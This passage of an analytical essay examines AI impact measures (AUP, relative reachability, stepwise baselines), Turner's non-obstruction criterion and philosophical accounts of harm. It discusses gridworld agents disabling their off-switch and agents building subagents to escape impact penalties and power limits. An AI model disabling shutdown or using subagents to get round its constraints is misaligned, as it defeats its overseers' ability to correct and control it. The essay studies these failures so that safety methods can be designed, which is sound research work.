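The version without a world model, which compares an action with doing nothing for one step, shows why rollouts matter. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because an agent pursuing that goal would disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty is 1. If the comparison instead uses a rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing,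 the agent is shut down and the penalty is close to 250.

The version of AUP that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five too if it uses the stepwise baseline and penalises gains, so those two choices probably explain most of AUP's success. The two research teams' findings conflict on the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalised with this baseline left the off-switch alone, while Turner's starting-state variant disabled it.

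*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test, with worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple local rules. It concluded that AUP and relative reachability needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli ran AUP on four SafeLife tasks with one random auxiliary reward. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with what they call modest overhead. This was an advance, but a grid of cells is a much simpler setting than those in which current AI systems write software and use the internet.

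### Why the stepwise baseline did not settle the matter

By 2020 the stepwise baseline with rollouts was widely considered the best choice. Krakovna then argued that it only replaces one problem with another. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop. From then on, the open door is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close it to keep strangers out.

In her second example, an agent drives along a straight road towards a red light with a pedestrian in front of it. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means running the light and hitting the pedestrian. The agent is penalized for this predicted death when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. At the light, driving on adds no further penalty, but braking probably does. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one in which the car never set off, so the agent has a reason to brake.

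Braking, closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are all forms of offsetting. Krakovna argues that offsetting is bad only if it undoes what the agent was supposed to achieve. A stepwise baseline removes both good and bad offsetting. She proposes returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to discourage the agent from undoing the task. If an intact vase incurs a penalty of 1 at every step, the designers can give the agent a reward of 2 for every step in which the vase is intact. Putting it back would then avoid the penalty of 1 but lose the reward of 2. If designers can't arrange such a reward, they can restart the baseline each time the agent earns a reward. A drawback is that the agent must keep track of how long ago the baseline started, which standard learning methods don't handle easily.

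Stuart Armstrong raised another objection, that the stepwise penalty makes an agent *dynamically inconsistent*, meaning that its current preferences conflict with its later ones. Such an agent might use resources now to restrict its own future choices. The red light example shows how a moving baseline could cause this. Before leaving home, the agent compares its plans with staying there, and prefers to brake at the light. At the light, it compares braking with driving on, and prefers to drive on. So while still at home, it would pay for brakes that lock automatically.

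This objection doesn't apply to every stepwise penalty. AUP assigns one penalty to each action in each state and adds the penalties up, so an agent that plans ahead with the right model has no reason to change its plan at the light. It would plan from the beginning to run the light, so the pedestrian would be no safer.

Armstrong's argument about subagents is more damaging. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, he imagines an agent that builds a second agent with the same task and then does nothing for ever. If the penalty compares only the next state, the first agent's behaviour then matches the baseline, so it incurs no penalty whatever the second agent does. Krakovna replied that rollouts would reveal the second agent's effects, and that designers could choose auxiliary rewards that any such agent would trigger. Armstrong answered that the first agent would still be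 penalised only once, when it builds the subagent, and that this penalty might be smaller than what it would lose by doing the task safely.

He also noted that the subagent escapes limits on power, even if rollouts detect what it does. Suppose there is an auxiliary reward for pressing a red button. An agent under AUP must not make the button much easier to reach, so it can't learn to teleport, but a subagent can, as long as it doesn't press the button. This happens because AUP is *indexical*, meaning it measures what this particular agent can do. With the inaction baseline, a measure of the world's condition that never refers to the agent treats the subagent's effects like any others. Non-obstruction has the same advantage, because people lose just as much whether an AI or its subagent takes something from them.

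### Whose ability does AUP preserve?

AUP and non-obstruction both use the term attainable utility, but AUP preserves the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, while non-obstruction protects people's ability to pursue their own goals. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) draws the same contrast and instead prioritizes a constraint on harm to the people an AI looks after.

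AUP penalises changes in what the robot can do, and these can be completely different from changes in what people can do. Suppose a robot changes the code on a workshop door and remembers the new one. It can still do everything it could do before, so its AUP penalty is zero, but a carpenter who wanted to build a shelf can no longer get in. If the robot then gives the carpenter its only set of tools, she can do more and the robot can do less, so AUP penalises the gift. AUP can also miss harm that happens far from the robot. Breaking a vase on the other side of the planet hardly affects what the robot can achieve, however much the vase's owner would miss it.

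AUP can stand in for non-obstruction if people are able to redirect the agent. Turner and colleagues designed it for situations where designers write a reward function, notice a mistake, correct it and let the agent carry on. If an agent in a factory hasn't broken the machines in the meantime, it can still do what the designers wanted all along. The designers can then use the abilities the agent has preserved, but not if they lose control of it.

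AUP is also a reasonable substitute if people and the agent depend on the same things, such as a clear floor or a working machine. The same is true if the main danger is that the agent takes control away from people, because AUP penalises gains in the agent's own ability and so can discourage it from acquiring the power it would need to do this. An AI could still harm people without changing its own power, as the robot did with the door code.

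This difference also lets non-obstruction do without two of AUP's design choices, the penalty on gains and the stepwise baseline. AUP has to penalise gains because an agent that escapes shutdown becomes more capable. Non-obstruction can ignore gains because an escape that harms people already counts as a loss to them. Ignoring gains also removes the usual reason for offsetting, since someone who wanted the vase intact is better off after the rescue, which non-obstruction allows. The vase experiments offer some support. An agent using undiscounted relative reachability that counted only losses did not put the vase back, even with the inaction baseline. Turner's criterion can therefore keep the never-switched-on baseline without the faults that led designers to adopt the stepwise one.

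### Nayebi's five ranked objectives

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes low impact one of five objectives in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. In order of priority, the agent should defer to people, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, have little impact and do its task. Each objective has a weight, from α₁ for deference to α₅ for the task, and the weights are far enough apart that a gain on the task can't outweigh a serious failure on a higher-priority objective.

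Nayebi's basic result concerns a one-round game in which the assistant can act at once and bypass the off-switch, turn itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, a person either approves the action or turns the assistant off. Neither the person nor the assistant sees the whole situation. Nayebi proves that an assistant with the right weights always waits, never lies and chooses the truthful message with the least impact. For example, if task scores lie between −1 and 1 and the smallest impact penalty above zero is 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy his conditions. If the smallest impact penalty is 0.01, the weight on impact has to be more than 200 times the weight on the task.

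A second theorem allows for errors. The probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

$$C\,(\varepsilon_{ctrl}+4\,\varepsilon_{model})$$

where ε_ctrl is how far its planning falls short of the best plan, ε_model is the error in its learned objectives and C depends on the weights. For the weights above, C is 7/3, so a planning error of 0.01 and a model error of 0.005 give a limit of 7%. The abstract describes the model error as a mean-squared error, which is a kind of average, but the theorem requires the error to be small for every possible history. A learned objective could be accurate on average and badly wrong in the one situation that matters, and the theorem would not cover it.

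The guarantees become much weaker over many rounds. The gaps between the weights must then be larger than anything the agent could gain or lose in later rounds, so the agent has to care very little about the future. The impact objective must weigh less than each of the three above it, so the weights add up to more than four times its own weight. With that total, the conditions can hold only if the discount factor is below 1/9, although the appendix claims that a factor below 1/3 is enough in the most favourable case. Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996 in their gridworlds. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but he doesn't show that clipping would preserve the gaps.

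Nayebi also wants people to end up better off than if they had shut the assistant down immediately. In the one-round game, he proves that they do, on average, if they switch the assistant off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and if shutdown itself does no harm on average. The result still holds if the assistant's errors are small enough. Over many rounds, the formula for the permitted error is useful only if the expected task score in every safe round is at least B, the highest possible score. Every safe round must therefore be perfect, and even then the permitted error is zero, so the theorem gives no useful assurance of benefit for a real system that runs for more than one round.

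The framework uses more than one baseline. It measures overall benefit against immediate shutdown, which is close to Turner's "off". It measures impact by comparing the agent's beliefs before and after each step, which assumes that nothing would have changed without the agent. This is a starting-state baseline that resets at every step. In the sushi restaurant, if an auxiliary objective values the uneaten dish, the customer eating it would count as the agent's impact. This problem does not matter for the one-round proofs, but it would for an assistant working among other people for a day.

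The impact objective also differs from AUP more than its name suggests. AUP measures how much the agent could still achieve, while Nayebi's formula measures how much the expected score of the present state has changed. The formula protects future options only if designers write them into the auxiliary objectives, as Nayebi does with an objective that scores 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't.

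### Other recent work on side effects

Other recent methods also let designers choose the null action, the one that counts as doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, and compare each action with a cautious alternative such as deferring to a person. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risks of AI agents, lets a contract define the null action. A payment or a sent email counts as a side effect if it changes something named in the contract and the agent can't quickly and cheaply undo it. This is workable for a bank, because the parties know in advance which records matter, but it doesn't protect anything the contract leaves out.

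In much of the work on language-model agents, researchers decide which changes are harmful instead of calculating a baseline. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for unwanted changes by testing finished agents, sometimes with another language model imitating the tools. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals when their instructions never mention the harm. Such a test can show that an agent ignores a particular harm, but researchers have to think of the harm first.

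An older proposal, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), aims to prevent harms that nobody has listed. It rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, without giving the agent a reason to interfere with changes other people make. The paper left worlds with random events for later work.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) contains the closest recent match to the switched-off baseline. Its mathematical model includes a separate rule for how the world changes if nobody deploys the agent. The value of that future to people is the *baseline value*, and any outcome worth less is harmful. The degree of harm is judged against a second reference point, the *orthogonal value*, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value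 is 20, an agent that lowers the result to 98 has done minor harm, such as breaking a vase, while one that lowers it to 25 has undone nearly everything people had built.

Marklund and colleagues average over their uncertainty about what people want, so a large gain under one possible set of preferences can offset a loss under another. Non-obstruction does not allow this. Both approaches need a rule for what would happen without the agent, including what people would do instead, such as switching on a different AI.

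## What if people would have switched on another AI instead?

Turner's inequality compares people who have switched on an AI with people who carry on without it, which might include switching on another AI. A commenter on Turner's post described someone who reboots and tries again when an AI fails to start, and so ends up with a second AI almost exactly like the one that failed. Testing the second AI means asking what would have happened if it had stayed off too, in which case the person would have started a third. The commenter called this an infinite "hall of mirrors" and expected people's attainable utility to be almost the same with the AI on as with it off, but admitted that the idea might be nonsense.

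Turner's formula allows people to switch on another AI instead. The policy pol(P) covers whatever people would do, which could include leaving an AI off on Monday and starting a copy on Tuesday. The copy would behave just as the original would have, so both sides of the inequality would depend on the behaviour we are trying to judge.

The size of the problem depends on why the AI is off. If a fuse has blown, people will almost certainly try again. If they left the AI off because they distrusted it, they may not try again, though a colleague or another company might.

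### What a copy does to the test

A small model shows how much damage the regress can do. Take one goal, and let

- v be its value with the AI on;
- b be its value if people rely on their own efforts;
- r be the chance that, with the AI off, people start a working copy;
- c be what starting the copy costs them.

With the AI off, people get v − c if they start a copy and b if they don't, so the value is

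$$r(v-c)+(1-r)\,b$$

The AI is non-obstructive for this goal if v is at least as large as that. Subtracting rv from both sides and dividing by 1 − r gives

$$v\;\ge\;b-\frac{rc}{1-r}$$

If copies cost nothing to start, the condition is v ≥ b for any r less than 1. A copy would give people the same v as the original, so its contribution cancels from both sides. The possibility of starting a copy therefore doesn't change the result, and the AI passes exactly when it does at least as well for people as they would do by themselves.

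The same threshold appears if we suppose that every copy fails to start. After each failure, people try again with probability r, losing c in value with each attempt. Otherwise they give up and rely on their own efforts, which are worth b. Let W be the value of their position after a failure. Another failed attempt returns them to that position with c less, so W = r(W − c) + (1 − r)b, which gives W = b − rc/(1 − r). On average they make r/(1 − r) more attempts, and W is the value of their own efforts minus the losses from those attempts. The regress therefore ends when people stop rebooting and do something else.

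The threshold is lower if starting a copy loses some value, c. Suppose people's own efforts are worth 10 and c is half a point. If people would start a copy half the time, the AI needs a value of at least 9.5 to pass. If they would start one 95% of the time, it needs only 0.5. An AI that lowers the attainable value for a goal from 10 to 1 would then pass, because without it people would almost certainly have lost half a point starting another just as bad. If they are certain to start a copy, we can no longer divide by 1 − r, and the original inequality reduces to v ≥ v − c, which every AI satisfies, including one that kills everybody.

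The margin ε, the small loss that Turner tolerates, causes trouble even if copies are free. Suppose b is 10, v is 4 and the margin is 0.5. Compared with people's own efforts, the AI costs them 6 points. If they would start a copy half the time, the measured loss is 3 points and the AI fails. If they would start one 95% of the time, the measured loss is only 0.3 and the AI passes. With the margin included, the condition becomes

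$$v\;\ge\;b-\frac{rc+\varepsilon}{1-r}$$

so a 95% chance of a restart multiplies the margin by 20. Turner wanted the margin to excuse a few pence of electricity. Here it excuses an AI that takes all 10 points.

The commenter was therefore right that the two landscapes come close together. This does not by itself make the strict test wrong, but it shrinks the differences, so a tolerance meant for trivial losses also lets serious ones through. Benefits look smaller too. An AI that raises attainable utility for the goal from 10 to 16 appears to add only 0.3 if people would have started a copy 95% of the time. The chance of a restart also varies with the goal, because pol(P) does. The test can therefore rule out very little for people who keep trying, even if it is demanding for those who give up quickly.

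### Rivals instead of copies

A different AI doesn't cancel in this way. If there is a probability q that people would otherwise end up with a rival AI whose value to them is w, the value with the original AI off is qw + (1 − q)b. The standard the original AI has to meet then depends on how good or bad the rival is.

Suppose people's own efforts are again worth 10, but there is a 90% chance that, without this AI, a rival will reduce the value to 0. The AI now needs to reach only 1, so one that lowers people from 10 to 2 counts as non-obstructive. The opposite error occurs if the rival would instead have raised the value to 20. The standard is then 19, and an AI that raises people from 10 to 14 counts as obstructive.

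Competition between developers can also make harmful AIs count as non-obstructive. Suppose two companies each have an AI that would reduce people's attainable utility from 10 to 2, and running both does no more damage than running one. If either company holds back, the other will go ahead. Neither AI is obstructive, because people would still have had 2 without it, but together the AIs reduce people's attainable utility by 8.

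Turner has acknowledged that a group of non-obstructive AIs may push the world in a bad direction. In defence, he argues that many properties of parts don't carry over to the whole. For example, a system built from corrigible parts need not be corrigible. That is logically fair, but people still need a test for the group. Comparing both AIs on with both off gives a loss of 8, which is the answer they would want. However, they would first have to decide which AIs belong together, and a chip supplier, a cloud provider and a dozen smaller developers might all have some claim to be included.

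Another AI can also distort the outcome when the first AI is switched on. Suppose the first AI takes away 6 of people's 10 points, and they launch a second AI that restores all 6. They end up with 10, the same as without either AI, so the first AI passes the test despite the damage it did. Turner's time limit of a year or so excludes such repairs only if they come late enough.

When Turner and Joe Collman, a critic of the criterion, disagreed about it, Adam Shimi noticed that they had different baselines in mind. Turner's was a world without AI, while Collman's was a world without *this* AI, which might still contain other AIs, along with any other means people have of reshaping the world. Shimi thought Collman's assumption more realistic if there are several powerful AIs or developers.

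### People's own power for a month

Turner replied to the commenter that the regress was an interesting thought experiment but mattered little for his intended use of the concept. He wanted a common-sense reading of the "off" world, as what we would reasonably achieve if we pursued our goals by our own power. To exclude disasters that would soon have happened anyway, he suggested limiting the comparison to, say, a month. He could easily imagine what he would achieve by himself in that time, and it didn't include starting another AI. He gave Collman a similar answer about a rival that destroys the world whatever people want, saying he thought it was silly to use such a world as a comparison in this kind of analysis.

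The algebra supports him on exact copies. If restarts are free and there is no margin, an AI passes only if v ≥ b, which is the comparison with people's own efforts that he asks for. His reply extends this to cases where costs and margins would have obscured it. It also gives more sensible verdicts about an AI's effect on people when there are rival AIs. The table gives the numbers from the examples above, which all use a margin of 0.5.

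| AI | Value with it on | Value with only this AI off | Value of people's own efforts | Passes if only this AI is off? | Passes against people's own efforts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a 95% chance of a free copy | 4 | 4.3 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Harmful, with a 90% chance of a ruinous rival | 2 | 1 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Helpful, with a 90% chance of a better rival | 14 | 19 | 10 | No | Yes |

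But with this reply, the test no longer measures the effect of deciding to switch the AI on. The original test compared two predictions of what would actually happen. Now the "on" side is still a prediction, but the "off" side is an imagined world in which people refrain from something they would have done. Suppose an AI would leave people with 6 points and their own efforts would give them 10, but if they leave the AI off, a rival is certain to appear tomorrow and leave them with 0. Switching the AI on gives them 4 points less than their own efforts would, but it is still the better of their two choices.

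It is also unclear what people's "own power" includes. Radiologists already use software to help them read scans. Suppose their work is worth 10 with this software, 7 without it, and 8 with a new AI that replaces it. The new AI passes if "own power" means reading scans without software, but fails if it means reading them with the software radiologists use now.

A month is too short for many goals. Suppose a man wants to grow an orchard. After a month he has a row of saplings, whether he has no AI or one that has slowly begun to contaminate the groundwater, so the comparison shows no loss. We could value the saplings by the fruit they will eventually bear, but then we would have to forecast the next ten years, including the rival AIs that the month was supposed to exclude. A longer limit has the same drawback. The limit must be long enough for the AI's effects to appear but short enough that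 people would not have used another AI, and for slow goals there may be no such limit.

### Is there a clean world without powerful AI?

Collman objected that Turner had replaced a simple idea with an obscure one. "This system is off" is easy to understand, though it may be hard to calculate. Turner needs something closer to "nothing that powerfully reshapes the world ever comes about", and removing even every AI doesn't guarantee that. Collman pointed out that people might repeatedly improve their own biology and connect their minds more closely, and eventually become as powerful as any machine. He doubted that excluding this too would leave any natural or clearly defined world.

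Collman also doubted that the comparison would work once other AIs exist. Suppose the designers of a non-obstructive AI, X, compared it with a world that has no powerful optimisers, meaning no systems or people able to steer the future strongly towards a goal. X allows someone to build Y, an AI that favours a narrow group of goals, because people still do better with Y than they would in that world. Y then makes its favoured future irreversible. Collman argued that from then on X has to defend Y's future or shut down, even if X could have stopped Y, because stopping Y would hurt anyone who wanted what Y provides.

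Whether this follows depends on what we compare X with after Y has acted. Suppose every goal is worth 10 in the world without powerful optimisers, and Y makes one goal worth 40 and the rest worth 11. X could intervene so that every goal is worth 25. If we compare this with leaving X off from now on, people with the favoured goal lose 15 points, so X may not intervene. If we compare it with the original world, everyone gains 15 points, so X may intervene. The first comparison has the open-door problem that Krakovna found with stepwise baselines, which include each change as soon as it has happened. Turner can avoid this problem by holding the baseline fixed, but only if he can say what that baseline contains.

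Collman advised that if we want an AI to leave people better off than some moderate level of ability, roughly equal for every goal, we should state that level directly instead of searching for an imaginary world that produces it. This would eliminate the regress, but it would also remove much of what makes Turner's criterion attractive, because the "off" world is supposed to supply the numbers. Without it, somebody has to choose a minimum level for every goal in the set, and a minimum below what people can already do would permit an AI to make them worse off.

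### The heart attack and the cannonball

Philosophers who study harm have met the same difficulty. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the *counterfactual comparative account* as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. Non-obstruction is a forward-looking version of this account, applied to each goal in a set.

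The standard objection is *preemption*, in which one bad event prevents a backup cause from doing as much damage or more. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would otherwise have killed him. The counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which seems absurd. An AI that ruins people's prospects shortly before a rival AI would have done so is like the heart attack, and the rival is like the cannonball.

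LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), a notice of a paper by the doctoral student Adam Wingårdh, calls these accounts dominant and says that objections from special cases have limited force. A moral theory can perhaps set aside a backup cause, such as a second cannonball that arrives a millisecond after the first, as a rare exception. This is harder for non-obstruction, because backup causes are normal if several companies are racing to build similar AI systems.

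One proposed repair is close to Turner's switched-off baseline. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman proposes that you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. In his main example, Knight chokes a philosopher named Phil, but would have torn Phil's arms off if he hadn't learned to manage his anger. The usual account compares the choking with the dismemberment and implies that Knight does no harm, whereas Immerman compares it with Knight leaving Phil in peace and concludes that the harm is serious.

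This also gives the right answer when someone does good but might have done better. Immerman imagines cheering up a sad friend with kind words when he would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which she would have enjoyed more. On the usual account, the kind words harmed her. Similarly, the AI that raises people from 10 to 14 fails Turner's test if people would otherwise have started one that raises them to 20.

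Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply that Immerman's account fails if an agent does several things at once. That probably matters less for non-obstruction, which treats everything an AI does after activation as a single policy and doesn't require us to identify which of its actions did the damage.

A more serious limitation here is that the basic comparison removes only what the same agent would have done instead. If a company does nothing, it doesn't start a copy of its AI, so the AI is no longer compared with a copy of itself. But a competitor can still launch a rival AI, just as the cannonball still hits Batman whatever happens to his heart.

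### Holding the backup still

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) deal with backup causes by using a stricter idea of causation. They represent a situation as a set of variables, with an equation for how each depends on the others. To test whether an event caused an outcome, they change the event and see whether the outcome changes, but they may hold some of the other variables at their actual values.

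In Batman's case, one variable represents whether he has a heart attack and another whether the cannonball kills him. The cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If we remove the heart attack and let everything else follow, the cannonball kills him, so he still dies. But if we remove the heart attack and hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

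Beckers and colleagues hold that an event harms someone if it causes the actual outcome instead of a better one and the actual outcome is worse than a *default utility*, a level that the person could reasonably expect. The default separates harm from a failure to benefit. If Batman decides not to give his friend Robin a set of golf clubs, he doesn't harm Robin, who would be better off with the clubs but has no reason to expect them. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, we might set the default higher and conclude that Batman had harmed him.

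They also give the example of an autonomous military drone that has to decide whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. One holds refugees and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees, but the drone cannot be certain which is which. It is programmed to do what is best for the refugees, but it bombs their camp by mistake. The refugees would have died even if the drone had done nothing, so by a simple comparison they are no worse off. But if we hold fixed the fact that the rebels didn't attack, the refugees would have survived without the bombing, so the drone harmed them.

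Turner could use the same device. When people switch on an AI, the copy stays in its box and the rival company keeps its machine off. We can hold those facts fixed and ask what people would have achieved without the AI. In the simple model, the answer is b, the value of their own efforts. This gives Turner's appeal to our own power a more exact meaning. It also answers part of Collman's complaint, since we no longer have to describe a world in which nothing powerful ever arises. We only keep off the systems that stayed off because this one came on. AIs that were already running, such as the radiologists' software, stay on in the "off" world even if the new AI replaces them, because people would still have been using them.

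If two companies are already running harmful AIs and either AI would do the same damage alone, holding one fixed doesn't help identify the cause, because switching off the other makes no difference. Beckers and colleagues allow a combination of events to be a cause, so the two AIs together cause the loss and each is part of the cause.

The philosopher Neil Feit reaches a similar result with *plural harm*, in which several events together harm a person if she would have been better off if none of them had happened. Such a group of events is harder to find when the backup never happens. Knight choked Phil but never dismembered him, so Feit groups the choking with the rage that would have led to the dismemberment. Critics answer that the rage doesn't guarantee a dismemberment, since Phil might have escaped, and that without the rage Knight might not have attacked him at all, in which case the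 rage alone would be the harm. For an AI whose rival never launched, the corresponding event would be the rival company's plan to launch, and similar doubts apply.

### Choosing the default action

Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual account but require anyone who asks about harm to name a *default action* for comparison. It may be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following the usual medical guidelines. If an action a leads to outcome y, its harm in a given situation is

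$$h=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,y^*)-U(a,y)\}\big]$$

where U measures how well off the person is, ā is the default action and y\* is the outcome the default would have produced. The average is taken over our uncertainty about y\*, given what actually happened. The function max{0, …} keeps losses separate from gains.

This separation matters because a death after treatment counts against the treatment only if the patient would have recovered untreated. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80% of patients recover. But the first treatment kills nobody, while half of those killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated.

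They prove that the gain in expected utility always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. The gain is 0.3 − 0 for the milder treatment and 0.4 − 0.1 for the more dangerous one. Turner's formula uses expected values, so both treatments have an impact of +0.3 on the goal of survival and both pass at the start. To distinguish them, we would need the formula for harm or Turner's stricter requirement that the condition continue to hold after activation.

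A default action alone doesn't solve preemption. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Bob would still have lost them had Alice taken the default action of leaving him alone. Richens and colleagues therefore also allow us to ignore some of the routes by which an action has its effects. If we ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, then Eve behaves in the default case as she actually did and steals nothing. Bob keeps his clubs in that case, so Alice's theft harmed him. They call this the *direct harm*. The *total harm*, which includes the effect on Eve, is zero.

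Blocking the route from Alice to Eve has the same effect as holding Eve's behaviour fixed, so Beckers and colleagues often agree with Richens and colleagues. They disagree about how much the person asking should decide. Beckers and colleagues object that people who can freely choose which routes to block can tailor the result. They also object that an action can never count as harmful if it is its own default. If following the guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them would not harm a patient who has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison and doesn't certify that an action is good, and that we can choose "no treatment" as the default for this patient.

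Richens and colleagues reply with a case where holding facts fixed leads us to blame someone wrongly. A soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot the soldier if his officer tries to rescue him, and the other will shoot him if the officer stays on the bank. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. Suppose we imagine that the officer had jumped in, but hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire. Then neither sniper fires and the soldier lives, so by Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed him. But no rescue could have succeeded, and Richens and colleagues think the officer merely failed to help.

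The same objection applies to Turner's comparison with people's own power. If a rival was certain to launch, the world in which people managed by themselves was never available, just like the soldier's rescue. An AI that leaves people 4 points worse off than in that world may not have taken anything they could have had.

A default utility can also miss harm that someone else repairs. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. If the default utility is the amount Bob started with, he is not below it, so Alice counts as having done no harm. But Bob would have been richer if Eve had made the same gift and Alice had stolen nothing. Alice is like the AI whose damage a second AI repairs. A fixed minimum for every goal, which Collman suggested, would also miss that AI's damage, while a measure of direct harm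 would record a loss of 6 points.

### When a worse AI was coming

The hardest cases are those in which the backup would have been worse. Richens and colleagues describe two that have exactly the same causal structure:

- Alice, a thief, steals one of Bob's two dollars. This prevents Eve from stealing both.
- Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot rescue him, shoots him so that he dies without pain.

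In both cases Bob gets an outcome worth 1. He would have had 2 if neither woman had acted and 0 if Eve had. The direct harm is 1 and the total harm is 0 in both cases, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob when she robbed him, and many would not say so when she shot him. Richens and colleagues conclude that "Did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer. We care about direct harm in the robbery, and about total harm in the shooting because Alice fired to spare him something worse.

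Non-obstruction cannot make that distinction, because Turner leaves out intentions. Suppose one company launches a mediocre AI for profit and happens to prevent the launch of a disastrous rival, while another company launches an identical AI solely to prevent it. If the payoffs are the same, any test based on outcomes must give the same result for both. We can still use the criterion to make both comparisons. We learn whether the AI takes away something people could otherwise do for themselves by assuming the rival stays off, and whether people should switch the AI on by assuming the rival is free to launch. Turner needs both answers because he wants the criterion to explain what makes an AI safe to activate. With only the first, people might refuse their best remaining option, and with only the second, they might call an AI harmless because its competitor was just as dangerous.

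Some actions pass one comparison and fail the other. Beckers and colleagues say that such an action harms someone, but does not *strictly* harm them, if the alternative would have led to something even worse. In their example, a self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead in its path. The manufacturer assumes that Bob, the driver, needs ten seconds to take control, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him slightly. If the only alternative was to hit the other vehicle, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

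Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt. If we add this option to the model and believe what he says about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer can agree on every fact about the crash and still disagree about which options to include. A company that claims somebody else would have launched a worse AI is in the manufacturer's position. Its argument works if the only choices were its own machine and the rival's, but not if the company could have persuaded the rival to wait or built a safer machine in time.

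## Whose goals does the rule protect?

Turner has to repeat the comparison for every goal in S, whichever "off" world he chooses, and most of those goals may belong to nobody. The woman who wants to reach the coast on Saturday may never play the cello. But if S includes playing the cello, an AI that stopped everyone from playing it would still fail, because she would be worse off if she had wanted to play. The people we would be if we had other goals are the *hypothetical people* whose losses count under the criterion.

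Turner counts the losses of hypothetical people as a hedge, since one of those people may turn out to be us. He doesn't claim that they have moral rights. He calls the result a counterfactual form of alignment, meaning alignment with goals that people might have as well as those they do have. This suggests that a goal belongs in S if we might have it now without realising it, or might come to have it later. Turner says only that S may be broad.

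### Too few goals, or too many

Suppose a town wants an AI to manage its river. The council puts three goals into S: clean drinking water, water for the fields and dry cellars. The AI encloses the river in a concrete channel, which improves all three, so the AI passes. But the residents also loved to swim there, and their attainable utility for swimming has dropped from 8 to 0. Adding lower water bills to S would not have helped, because the channel lowers bills too. A larger set protects a forgotten goal only if it includes another goal that the same actions would harm, such as fishing.

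With a single goal in S, the hedge disappears. The AI then only has to avoid harming the goal that its designers guessed.

S can also be too broad. If it includes torture, an AI that protects people from torturers fails the test. Leaving torture out fixes this but doesn't require the AI to prevent torture. The test only forbids obstructing goals in S, so an AI can pass while helping torturers as much as anyone else. Turner agrees that an AI that refused to serve plainly immoral goals would reduce misuse. In 2020, however, he worried more about accidents and thought such an AI would probably be hard to build.

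He also imagines an AI that lets people correct it only if it knows they are not trying to maximise torture. Most of us would probably still call it corrigible, and he thinks we would be fine as long as its beliefs were accurate. But if it mistook a surgeon for a torturer, she could not correct it, even though her real goal was in S.

The goal that nobody ever activates an AI, which Turner sets aside as silly, is one of many goals that every AI obstructs. In his kind of game, only one path leads to each end state. Strictly speaking, donuts with the AI off and donuts with the AI on are therefore different end states, and a payoff function can give 1 to the first and 0 to everything else. There is a function like this for every future that people can reach without the AI, so if S contained every possible payoff function, even an AI that sat idle after activation would fail.

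An obvious remedy is to admit only goals that treat the two donut endings alike. This removes the whole family, but also some ordinary wishes. A weaver may want her cloth to be the finest that anyone or anything can make, and a man may want to live in a town that runs its affairs without machines. Turner observes that any irreversible action makes some goal unachievable but need not impede most *meaningful* goals. Whoever chooses S has to decide whether the weaver's goal is meaningful.

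### Would an AI favour people who keep rebooting?

The commenter who described the "hall of mirrors", the regress of restarts, also expected it to distort which goals an AI serves. If people reboot the AI each time it fails to start, then after several hundred failures the only hypothetical people still trying are those who really like rebooting. The commenter argued that an AI at least weakly trying to maximise attainable utility will concentrate on these people and on anyone whose goals are easy to satisfy in other ways.

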